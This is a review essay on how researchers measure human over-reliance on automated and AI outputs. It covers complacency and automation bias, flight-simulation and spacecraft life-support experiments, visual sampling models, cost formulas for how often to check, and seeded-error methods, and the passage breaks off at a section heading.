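# Behavioural and physiological measures of over-reliance in human oversight of AI

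## What over-reliance is and what a measure of it must show

Over-reliance on automation means accepting or acting on a wrong automated output when adequate checking would have shown the error. The risk arises when a machine takes over a task and the person who used to do it supervises the machine instead, stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots and industrial plant operators have worked this way for decades. Radiologists now read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, and programmers approve code written by AI agents. Because the machine is usually right, most checks find nothing, and supervisors may come to check less often or less attentively. Researchers would like to detect this lapse before it causes an accident. The easiest method is to ask people how much they trust the system, but their answers may not predict who will miss an error.

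On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC9-82 crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, reports that US accident investigators found the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have made them confirm the position of the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings. The system meant to warn the crew that the plane was not ready for take-off gave no warning. Prinzel blames the crash partly on complacent reliance on the automation. That may well be right, but the skipped checklist does not establish that the crew were relying on the automation, because crews also skip checklists when they are interrupted or in a hurry.

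### The terms

An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. The Detroit crew made one if they left out the check because no alarm had sounded. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

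Two further terms describe how people come to make such errors. Automation complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. Automation bias is using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Neither has to lead to an error. An operator can under-check a reliable machine for years without accepting a wrong output, which is complacency but not over-reliance. Researchers long studied the two separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that both occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice did not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

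Older definitions treated complacency as a state of mind. In 1981 the aviation researcher Earl Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", and a 1976 NASA coding manual described it as self-satisfaction and an unjustified assumption that all was well. Prinzel notes that researchers agreed complacency was a serious problem but did not agree on how to measure it, or on much else. A definition based on how much people check is easier to test, but only if someone first establishes how much checking would have been right, since someone who rarely checks a reliable gauge may be acting sensibly.

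Over-reliance is distinct from trust. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as behaviour, whatever the person feels, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Someone with a deadline may approve the work of a system they hardly trust.

### Why acceptance proves nothing

An output is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. That gives four combinations.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
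|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance, if adequate checking would have shown the error | Appropriate rejection |

To measure over-reliance, a researcher must know which of the AI's outputs are wrong and check whether the supervisor rejects them. Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 outputs right. A careful supervisor who rejects exactly the five wrong ones has an acceptance rate of 95%. A careless supervisor who rejects five at random has the same acceptance rate, but catches on average only one wrong output in every four such batches. Accuracy is not much more helpful, because someone who approves all 100 outputs unread still ends up with 95% correct results.

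Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures alone can show whether the reliance was appropriate.

Accepting a wrong output can be ambiguous evidence of over-reliance, because the person might have made the same mistake unaided. Most of the experiments in the review therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Someone who starts with the right answer and switches to the machine's wrong one has clearly over-relied on it. If the person and the machine were both wrong from the start, and the final answer is wrong too, the traditional scoring scheme counts this as over-reliance. A newer scheme leaves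 it out because it includes only cases where the person and the machine first disagreed. The newer scheme is cleaner for yes-or-no decisions, but it doesn't carry over well to supervision. A programmer who hands a job to a coding agent has no first answer to compare with, and producing one would mean doing the delegated work themselves.

### The 1993 flight simulation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants did three tasks at once on a desktop flight simulator: they kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks by switching pumps, and supervised four gauges. Only the gauge task was automated. Occasionally a pointer's resting position shifted away from the middle of its scale. Normally the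 automation detected this malfunction, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press a key.

An earlier report from the same laboratory, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the first experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults each worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, with sixteen malfunctions per block. The automation caught 14 of the 16 in every block for a quarter of the participants, a reliability of 87.5%, and 9 of the 16 for another quarter, or 56.25%. For the remaining half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants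 had to catch whatever it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. On average, people whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for people whose automation stayed constant. Their tracking and fuel management were no worse, so they did not catch more failures by neglecting the other tasks. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never reached the level of the others.

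The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were about as bad at catching them as people whose automation missed two. If complacency came from believing that the machine was good, one would expect complacency to disappear when the machine fails nearly half the time. The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an impression of a device early on and do not revisit it while the device keeps behaving the same way. The results fit that account, although the researchers did not measure those impressions.

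In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly every failure whether the reliability varied or not. This matters for defining over-reliance because it shows that people could have found the failures by attending to the gauges. It also suggests that competition between tasks caused the misses in the first experiment. A 1989 air traffic control experiment, in which people had a single task and the automated aid failed twice in two hours, had not produced the same pattern. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second.

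The 1993 team recorded whether people caught the failures and how fast. They measured neither attention nor trust, and inferred complacency from the misses. But participants may have stopped looking at the gauges, glanced at them without registering anything, or simply followed the instruction to focus on the other two tasks. A 1997 follow-up, which Prinzel describes, moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people with constant automation still missed failures. An awkward screen position therefore does not fully explain the misses, but the result does not show where people were looking either. Inferring complacency from misses also risks circularity, because if "complacency" just means a low detection rate, it cannot explain that rate. Explaining it would require a separate measure of checking or attention.

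Another worry is that the simulated automation failed too often to be realistic. Even at its better setting it missed one malfunction in eight, and a cockpit system with that record would not stay in service. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) therefore let the automation fail only once in a thirty-minute session. People who had all three tasks were less likely to catch this failure than to catch engine malfunctions when they had no automation, and more of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the gauges did equally well early and late. Poor monitoring therefore does not depend on an implausibly high failure rate. The drawback of this more realistic design is that each participant yields only one hit or miss, which is very little data for comparing individuals.

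### Belief, action and result

A measure of over-reliance may capture what a person believes about their own checking, what they do, or whether they catch the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of programmers who supervise an AI coding agent, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) call these perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. They measure perceived oversight with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. They measure behavioural oversight by logging actions such as rereading the requirements, running the code by hand and questioning the agent. To measure effective oversight, they plant a defect in the agent's code and record whether the programmer resolves it.

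Confidence, activity and results don't always agree. Participants in the study were often highly confident about code whose defect they had missed, and some ran checks that could never have exposed it. Activity alone is a poor guide. A regular AI user told the researchers in an interview that a long exchange with an agent may consist of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever didn't work, and a person who sits still may be reading closely. Results also have a limitation, since a programmer who notices the defect but fails to repair it gets the same score as one who never noticed, but they are the only one of the three that directly shows whether the oversight worked.

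The planted defect is a seeded error, a known fault that a researcher places among the outputs so that misses can be counted. The automation failures in the flight simulator were seeded errors too. Seeding solves the problem of the five unknown outputs because the researcher knows in advance which ones are wrong. It also allows the researcher to test every other measure by whether it predicts how well people catch the seeded errors. If people who spend longer on an output, or look more often at the evidence, do not catch more of them, then time and looking do not measure over-reliance.

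The method also works for open-ended tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give false information and to stand by it when challenged. In one task, participants summarised a scientific article, and the chatbot's version contained eleven altered facts. In the other, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot made twenty false claims about details such as admission prices. The measure of over-reliance in both tasks was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work. Participants could have caught the errors, since they had the article for the first task and a search engine for the second. A weakness of this measure is that someone who wrote a very short summary would keep few errors even without checking anything.

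Seeding errors has limits whether a person or an AI does the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many various AI reviewers found. The best found 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were deletions of information from the paper. A human reviewer might easily miss them too, and it would be unfair to call that over-reliance without first showing that adequate checking would have found them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged nearly everything could have scored very well. A supervisor who rejects every output likewise catches every seeded error without separating good outputs from bad, so a test also needs correct outputs that the person ought to accept. Litvak also does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. If planted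 errors are easier to spot than natural ones, a score based on them will overstate how well the supervisor checks.

Researchers can judge five types of measure by this standard. Verification behaviour is any observable action a person takes to gather evidence about an output before accepting it, such as opening a source document or running a test. Response latency is the time between the appearance of an output or a piece of evidence and the person's response to it. Eye tracking records where the eyes rest and for how long, usually within regions of the display defined by the researcher. Physiological measures use signals such as skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size to estimate arousal, the activation of the body. In questionnaires, including trust scales, people report how far they trust a system or how carefully they checked it. Because questionnaires take little effort to administer,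 each of the other four measures is worth using only if it predicts missed errors better.

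## How much checking is enough

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the early experiments, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with other work should check reliable automation only rarely, because each check takes time from that work. They will then miss some failures, even if they divide their time as well as possible.

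In the 1993 flight simulation, faults stayed visible for ten seconds. If the best division of attention allows one glance at the gauges every 20 seconds, someone who keeps to that schedule will catch half the faults. A glance every 30 seconds would catch a third, which is about what people with constant automation managed. The objection doesn't fully excuse them, because people with variable automation caught far more without neglecting their other tasks, though they may have made an extra effort that the experiment did not record.

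Moray and Inagaki proposed comparing how often a person samples the automation with how often an ideal supervisor would. They called someone who samples less than the ideal complacent, someone who samples more sceptical, and someone who matches it "eutactic", meaning well calibrated. Moray returned to the scheme in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). The sceptic catches the most failures and so would rank best on detection rates alone, but neglects other work.

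The distinction also affects who gets the blame. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". If a eutactic supervisor would still miss too many failures, the system needs an alarm or the supervisor needs less to do.

### How often people look at a dial

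The best-known proposal for an ideal rate of checking comes from John Senders, who studied how people watch instrument panels. Senders, Elkind and colleagues explain in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966) that an observer has to sample distant dials in turn because the eyes cannot rest on two at once. Senders proposed that the ideal rate for each dial depends on how fast its reading changes.

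His reasoning rests on the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds, someone who looks every ten seconds finds it in the same place each time and may conclude that it is standing still. They have to look at least twice per swing to reconstruct the movement. A real signal mixes slow and fast swings, and its bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest, so the theorem requires 2W looks per second. An observer who can read the pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W.

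Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, describe how Senders tested this. In an experiment published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of glances per second rose linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, not far from the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials and five high school students, the relationship was just as linear, but the slope fell to 0.61. The table compares the line from the later experiments with the theorem for three of the six dials.

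| Bandwidth of the dial | Glances per minute required (2W) | Required if the observer also reads speed (W) | Glances per minute on Senders's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 0.20 Hz | 24 | 12 | 18.1 |
| 0.48 Hz | 57.6 | 28.8 | 28.4 |

People looked at the slowest dial far more often than either version of the theorem requires. They looked at the fastest dial half as often as they should have if they read only the pointer's position at each glance, but almost exactly as often as they should have if they also read its speed. The same eye movements would therefore count as complacent or eutactic depending on what people read at each glance, which cannot be determined by counting glances.

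Senders had only ten participants across these experiments, and his cameras could not record eye movements in sync with the pointers. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and an eye tracker taking 2,000 readings a second, and found nearly the same line. Senders had trained people for more than ten hours because he believed they had to learn how each dial behaved, while the new participants practised for only 20 seconds with a single dial. The similar results suggest that people respond mostly to what a pointer is doing at that moment, which they can partly see from the corner of the eye. The new participants were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away.

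Pointers crossed their limits about once a second, and participants missed about half the crossings, meaning they did not press the key within half a second. They had no other task and no automation to rely on, so it would be odd to call them complacent. Their results support Moray and Inagaki's point that busy displays cause misses by themselves.

Senders had suspected that people do not sample at fixed intervals. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, describe three models from his doctoral thesis. In the periodic model, the observer looks at each dial on a regular schedule. In the random constrained model, each dial has a fixed probability of being looked at next. In the conditional model, the time until the next look depends on the last reading, so an observer who has just seen a pointer close to its limit returns sooner. The 2018 data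 fit the conditional model better than the periodic one. This complicates any standard based on looks per minute, because two people can look equally often while only one of them looks when it matters.

The sampling theorem has another drawback as a standard for supervising automation. It gives the rate needed to follow every movement of a signal, but a supervisor usually needs only to notice when something has gone wrong. A gauge that the automation holds steady has almost no bandwidth, so under the theorem a supervisor would hardly ever need to check it, however dangerous a failure might be.

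### What draws the eye and what deserves a look

The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced, takes importance into account. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something stands out, and effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how likely the observer thinks a change is, which corresponds to bandwidth in a dial task. Value is how much it matters to notice the change. People are more likely to look at a place when its salience, expectancy or value is higher, and less likely when looking there takes more effort.

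The dial replication suggests that effort affects where people look. The slope relating glances to bandwidth was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but 0.44 when fast dials were in the corners, the layout that required the most eye movement. In that layout, people looked less at the fast dials and more at slow ones in the middle.

SEEV is mainly a model of where people do look, and Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe its use for that purpose in MIDAS, software that simulates human operators. To turn it into a standard for where people should look, one would keep expectancy and value, which are reasons to look, and drop salience, which may have nothing to do with the task. Effort is harder to classify. Moving the eyes takes time, so a supervisor has some reason to limit eye movements, but a badly placed gauge can be the most important one. SEEV may predict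 that a pilot will neglect such a gauge, but the prediction doesn't show that the neglect is acceptable.

The four factors are also hard to separate. Eisma and colleagues point out that a high-bandwidth dial moves faster, which makes it more salient, and that people may assume a fast dial is important. To know how much checking is right, a researcher would need to establish the values independently, for example from the consequences of missing each event.

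### Putting a price on looking

In 1966 Jaime Carbonell modelled instruments as a queue for one person's attention, since looking at one means postponing the rest. The risk attached to each instrument is the harm from letting it pass its limit multiplied by the probability that it will, which grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gives a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between samples to get the greatest benefit.

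People can check too often as well as too rarely. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly drifting signal and were penalised for each sample they took and for inaccuracy. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were best. In Moray and Inagaki's terms, they were sceptical. But deciding when to sample was central to that task, so the result may not carry over to someone who has several tasks to do and an automated system that seems to be working well.

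Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) models the kind of flight simulation used in the complacency experiments. It assigns a penalty to each way a participant might divide attention among the tasks and identifies the strategy with the lowest penalty. That strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, so on this model, higher reliability does not justify watching the automation less.

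When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, however, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor performance. If familiarity with a reliable machine makes people less vigilant, their monitoring should get worse. This is a good argument against gradual decline, but a weaker one against complacency defined as checking less than a standard requires, because a person can improve steadily and still fall short. Nor does inefficient monitoring establish complacency, since checking too often is also inefficient.

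### An illustration for continuous monitoring

A simple formula shows how such a standard works. Suppose a supervisor checks a system every T hours, each check costs c, the system fails λ times per hour on average, and an undetected failure costs m for every hour it lasts. Checking costs c/T per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so failures cost λmT/2 per hour. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and raise the second, and the total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

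T = √(2c/λm).

The numbers below are invented for illustration. A check takes 5 seconds of working time, and a failure wastes 600 seconds of working time for each hour it goes undetected. The table shows what happens to someone who checks once an hour.

| | One failure per 10 hours (λ = 0.1) | One failure per 100 hours (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | about 24 minutes | about 77 minutes |
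| Lowest possible cost per hour | 24.5 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Cost per hour with hourly checks | 35 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Verdict on hourly checks | Complacent | Sceptical |

The behaviour is identical in both columns, and only the failure rate differs. Compared with checking at the best interval, the complacent supervisor loses more than ten seconds an hour, and the sceptical one loses about a quarter of a second. Waiting twice or half as long as the best interval raises the total time lost by only 25%, so a small departure from that interval is poor evidence that anything is wrong with the supervisor.

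Reliability matters in this formula, unlike in Bagheri and Jamieson's model. In the 1993 simulation, the worse automation failed three and a half times as often as the better one, so under the formula, people with the better automation should wait almost twice as long between looks. But a supervisor who must catch every failure within ten seconds has to look at least every ten seconds, however rare failures are. Researchers may disagree about whether a participant was complacent because they disagree about how serious a miss is.

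### An illustration for single outputs

Someone who reviews an AI system's outputs one at a time must instead decide whether to check each one at all. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through wastes 60 minutes. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, a check saves 0.8 × 60 × p = 48p minutes on average. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes when p is greater than 2/48, or about 4%.

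Checking every output is just worthwhile when a system gets 95 of 100 outputs right, but not when it gets 97 right. A reviewer who accepts everything from the more accurate system unread will let through three errors per hundred outputs without being complacent by this standard. Whether those acceptances count as over-reliance depends on what "adequate" means. A two-minute check would probably have exposed the errors, but by this calculation the reviewer had no reason to make it. If each error wastes ten hours instead of one, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 0.4%, so the same reviewer is clearly careless.

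Reviewers can usually make a partial check instead of choosing between a full check and none. A one-minute check that catches 60% of errors is worth making once about 2.8% of outputs are wrong, which includes the system that gets 97% right. Some outputs are also riskier than others. Suppose the 3% average comes from a tenth of outputs that are wrong 21% of the time and a remainder that are wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who can tell them apart should check the risky tenth and leave the rest. An experimenter who counts only the number of checks would score this reviewer the same as one who checked a random tenth.

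### What the formulas leave out

Both calculations assume that the supervisor knows how often the system fails. At the rates in the monitoring example, a two-hour session will usually pass without any failure, so it gives the supervisor almost no evidence about whether to check every 24 minutes or every 77. People also learn the failure rate by checking, so a reviewer who stops checking a good system will not find out when an update makes it worse. This is a reason to check more than the calculated amount, especially when a system is new or has just changed.

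The monitoring formula also assumes that every look reveals a failure if there is one. If a distracted supervisor notices the failure on only half of their looks, it lasts three times as long on average at the same checking rate, and the best interval between looks shrinks from 24 minutes to 14. A record of how often supervisors check can therefore make one seem eutactic when they are checking far too rarely for how little they notice.

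It is also hard to put a value on errors and checks. The formulas count 60 errors that each waste a minute the same as one that wastes an hour, but few people would accept that kind of averaging for a plane crash. The burden of a check changes from moment to moment, since a pilot can spare five seconds more easily in level flight than during a landing. And the person who saves time by skipping a check is often not the one who suffers from the error, so the amount of checking that best suits a programmer may be too little for the people who use the program.

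Some process-control experiments avoid all these estimates by making complete checking the standard, so any omitted check counts as complacency. This makes scoring simple, but it is fair only if participants know they must check everything and have time to do it.

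## What people check before they accept an output

An experimenter who judges people against a standard of complete checking needs a task that clearly defines a complete check, and a record of whether each person carried it out. AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, provides both. Its five subsystems automatically keep conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something breaks, an alarm comes on, an automated aid diagnoses the fault, and the operator decides whether to order the matching repair. The operator has to click to see each of the tank levels, gas flows and history graphs that would confirm or refute the diagnosis, and each disappears again after ten seconds. The click log therefore records all the evidence the operator opened before deciding.

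In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey turned this log into a score. They listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and calculated the share that a person opened between acknowledging the alarm and ordering a repair. The score runs from 0 (no checking) to 1 (a complete check). Complete checking is a fairly reasonable standard here, since participants had practised for hours and the researchers had warned them to cross-check the aid. However, checking competed with two other tasks, which were recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

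### A worked case

This made-up example uses the kinds of faults and readings in the simulation. Suppose the alarm comes on and the aid reports a blocked oxygen valve. Several other faults could also have set off the alarm, and excluding them takes four readings.

| Reading | What it shows if the oxygen valve is blocked | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen history graph | Falling | A false alarm |
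| Oxygen flow | Close to zero | A faulty oxygen sensor |
| Oxygen tank level | Steady | A leak between the tank and the valve |
| Nitrogen flow | Normal | A fault in the mixer valve, which handles both gases |

An operator opens the oxygen graph, the oxygen flow and the temperature graph, and then orders the repair. The score is 2/4, or 0.5. The temperature graph doesn't count because it is not on the list. The tank level wouldn't count if the operator opened it only after ordering the repair.

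Suppose the aid diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve when the mixer valve has actually failed. The three oxygen readings look the same under either fault, so only the nitrogen flow can reveal the error. Someone who opens only the oxygen readings scores 0.75 but cannot catch the error, while someone who opens only the nitrogen flow scores 0.25 and may well catch it. The score is a fair indication of how thoroughly a person checks over many faults, but for a single fault, which reading they skipped matters more.

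In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain that the simplest faults required two readings and moderately complex ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions, in which the operator had to change something in the system to tell two similar faults apart. People completed 97.6% of the required steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the hardest.

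Most of the shortfall on the hardest faults came from people whose aid carried out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. They usually opened the readings but often skipped the interventions, which took the most time. Some of those omissions might be sensible under a standard that weighs the benefit of a check against the time it takes.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

Bahner and her colleagues tested whether people check more after seeing an aid fail than after only hearing that it can. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. Everyone heard that the aid might fail. During training, half of them also saw the aid raise no alarm for two faults. The others trained with an aid that caught all ten faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to announce the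 tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

When nothing seemed wrong, people who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for people who had only been warned about them. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of the group with that experience failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the warning-only group. By the second missed alarm the gap had nearly closed (18% and 22%), presumably because the warning-only group had by then experienced one.

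None of this made people more careful about accepting diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the listed readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 participants (74%) ordered the wrong repair for the last fault, with almost no difference between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the opposite pattern. It compared people who had only heard that the aid could fail with people who had also seen it give wrong diagnoses in training. Those who had seen the wrong diagnoses verified later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they opened no more readings than the others while the aid was reporting no problems.

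The kind of failure mattered because an alarm and a diagnosis call for different checks. Someone who has been caught out by a missed alarm learns to look at the system when nothing seems to be wrong, but has no new reason to distrust the diagnoses, which in this case had all been correct. Bahner and colleagues see this as a sign that operators can judge each function of a machine separately, which is desirable. A training course therefore has to include a failure of every function that operators are supposed to check. Researchers who measure only one kind of checking also cannot assume that a person who does well on it is careful in general, because people in this experiment who checked diagnoses more did not watch for missed alarms more.

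The proportion of people who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely between these experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that it was only 21% in the earlier one, or five people out of 24. The training may explain part of the gap, since half of those participants had already seen wrong diagnoses. But even if all five errors came from the other half, that half's error rate would be 42%, well below 74%. With groups of a dozen, some of the difference could easily be due to chance. I would not treat any of these percentages as the general rate at which people follow bad advice.

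### Does the score predict who misses the error?

In the 2008 experiment, the aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. During those faults, people who later caught its wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the listed readings, compared with 49% for people who later followed it.

This measure avoids the circularity of the early flight simulations because the score comes from occasions when the aid was right, so a person can score badly without having missed anything. It also produces a score every time the aid makes a diagnosis, not only when the aid fails. Before anything goes wrong, an employer could in principle use it to find people who are checking too little.

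However, only six people caught the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The result is also a correlation. People who understood the simulation better may have both opened more readings and recognised a contradiction sooner. If so, getting the others to open more readings would help them less than the figures suggest.

The measure of watching for missed alarms did less well. It separated the two training groups, but not the individuals who caught the first missed alarm from those who didn't, possibly because it counted readings opened per minute without comparing them with a list of the readings that needed checking. A person can open many readings but miss the right one, or open it a minute too early. The sample was also too small to detect anything but a large difference.

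### Making people answer for their performance

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors when they have a reason to check more. Participants did a simulated flight task, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to press, and participants could verify its recommendations on a second display. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions verified the recommendations more often and made fewer errors.

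This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers decided who was accountable. But it doesn't isolate the effect of checking, since accountable people may also have paid more attention to what they saw, and that alone could have reduced their errors.

Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable enough that an experimenter can add little. That would fit another finding of the study, that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this link only in an analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than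 the experiment with students, but it agrees with the AutoCAMS results and comes from working professionals.

### Opening is not understanding

In the 2008 experiment, about one in five of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Later experiments suggest this is a serious problem for the measure.

Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, while another 14 diagnosed faults without one. When the aid eventually made a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for a trained person to interpret. Yet 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to check it. People who caught the error and people who didn't differed in the time they spent on each reading, but not significantly in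 the share of readings they opened.

After a complete check, a person may still go wrong by noticing the contradiction and deciding to believe the aid anyway, or by looking at the reading without registering what it shows. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tried to distinguish these errors in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They had 88 students work with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis, stopped the simulation as soon as the student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

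Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not describe the contradictory evidence correctly, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The fifth described the evidence correctly but had no clear explanation for ignoring it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

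The researchers interpret the four cases as looking without seeing. I find this likely, but recall is an imperfect test of this. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember the readings as fitting it, even if they saw them correctly a minute earlier. The pilots in the 1998 study were similarly prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

The table sets the three experiments side by side.

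| | People using the aid | Average share of listed readings opened | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% | 17 (74%) | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 | 93.5% | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 92.0% with no earlier failure, 97.4% after one (half the participants) | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

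When people skipped a lot of evidence, skipping it accounted for most of the errors, and the score predicted who would make them. When nearly everyone opened nearly everything, scores varied little, and people with perfect scores made a large share of the remaining errors. The measure therefore works best for supervisors who have visibly stopped checking. It is much less useful for those who keep up a checking routine after they have stopped thinking about it, and telling people to check everything could well produce more of them.

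The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues also shows how far click counts can understate a change in checking. Half of the students were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 4.5% of them followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the rest. In the two groups whose checking the researchers compared, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Five percentage points of extra clicking seem unlikely to have prevented three-quarters of the errors, so the early failure probably also made people read what they opened.

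Even so, the clicks tracked this change better than a questionnaire did. Students rated their trust in the aid much lower after the early failure, but over about 20 correct diagnoses their ratings climbed back to roughly where they had started. Their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. Anyone looking only at the trust ratings near the end of the session would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

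### Whose list?

A checking score depends on which readings the researcher counts. Manzey and colleagues scored the same clicks against two lists, one containing only the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis beyond doubt and the other adding readings that were relevant but not essential. Over the session, people opened fewer and fewer of the non-essential readings, while their checking of the necessary ones held steady at about 93.5%. They appeared to grow complacent when scored against the longer list, but Manzey and colleagues interpret the decline as people learning which evidence mattered and dropping the rest.

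This also makes it risky to compare scores across experiments. The 2008 experiment scored people on the readings "relevant" to a diagnosis, and its 60% may be lower than the later figures of over 90% partly because its list of readings was longer.

In AutoCAMS, the researchers could work out which checks were necessary by analysing the task, because the later version has only nine possible malfunctions and each has known symptoms. Few real jobs are like that. Two experienced doctors may disagree about which test results are needed before accepting a diagnosis, and both may be right, since different evidence can support the same conclusion. A supervisor who verifies an output in a way the researcher didn't anticipate will look careless. Researchers can reduce this problem by having several experts list the necessary checks before anyone sees the data, and scoring only the checks they agree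 on.

### Evidence in plain view

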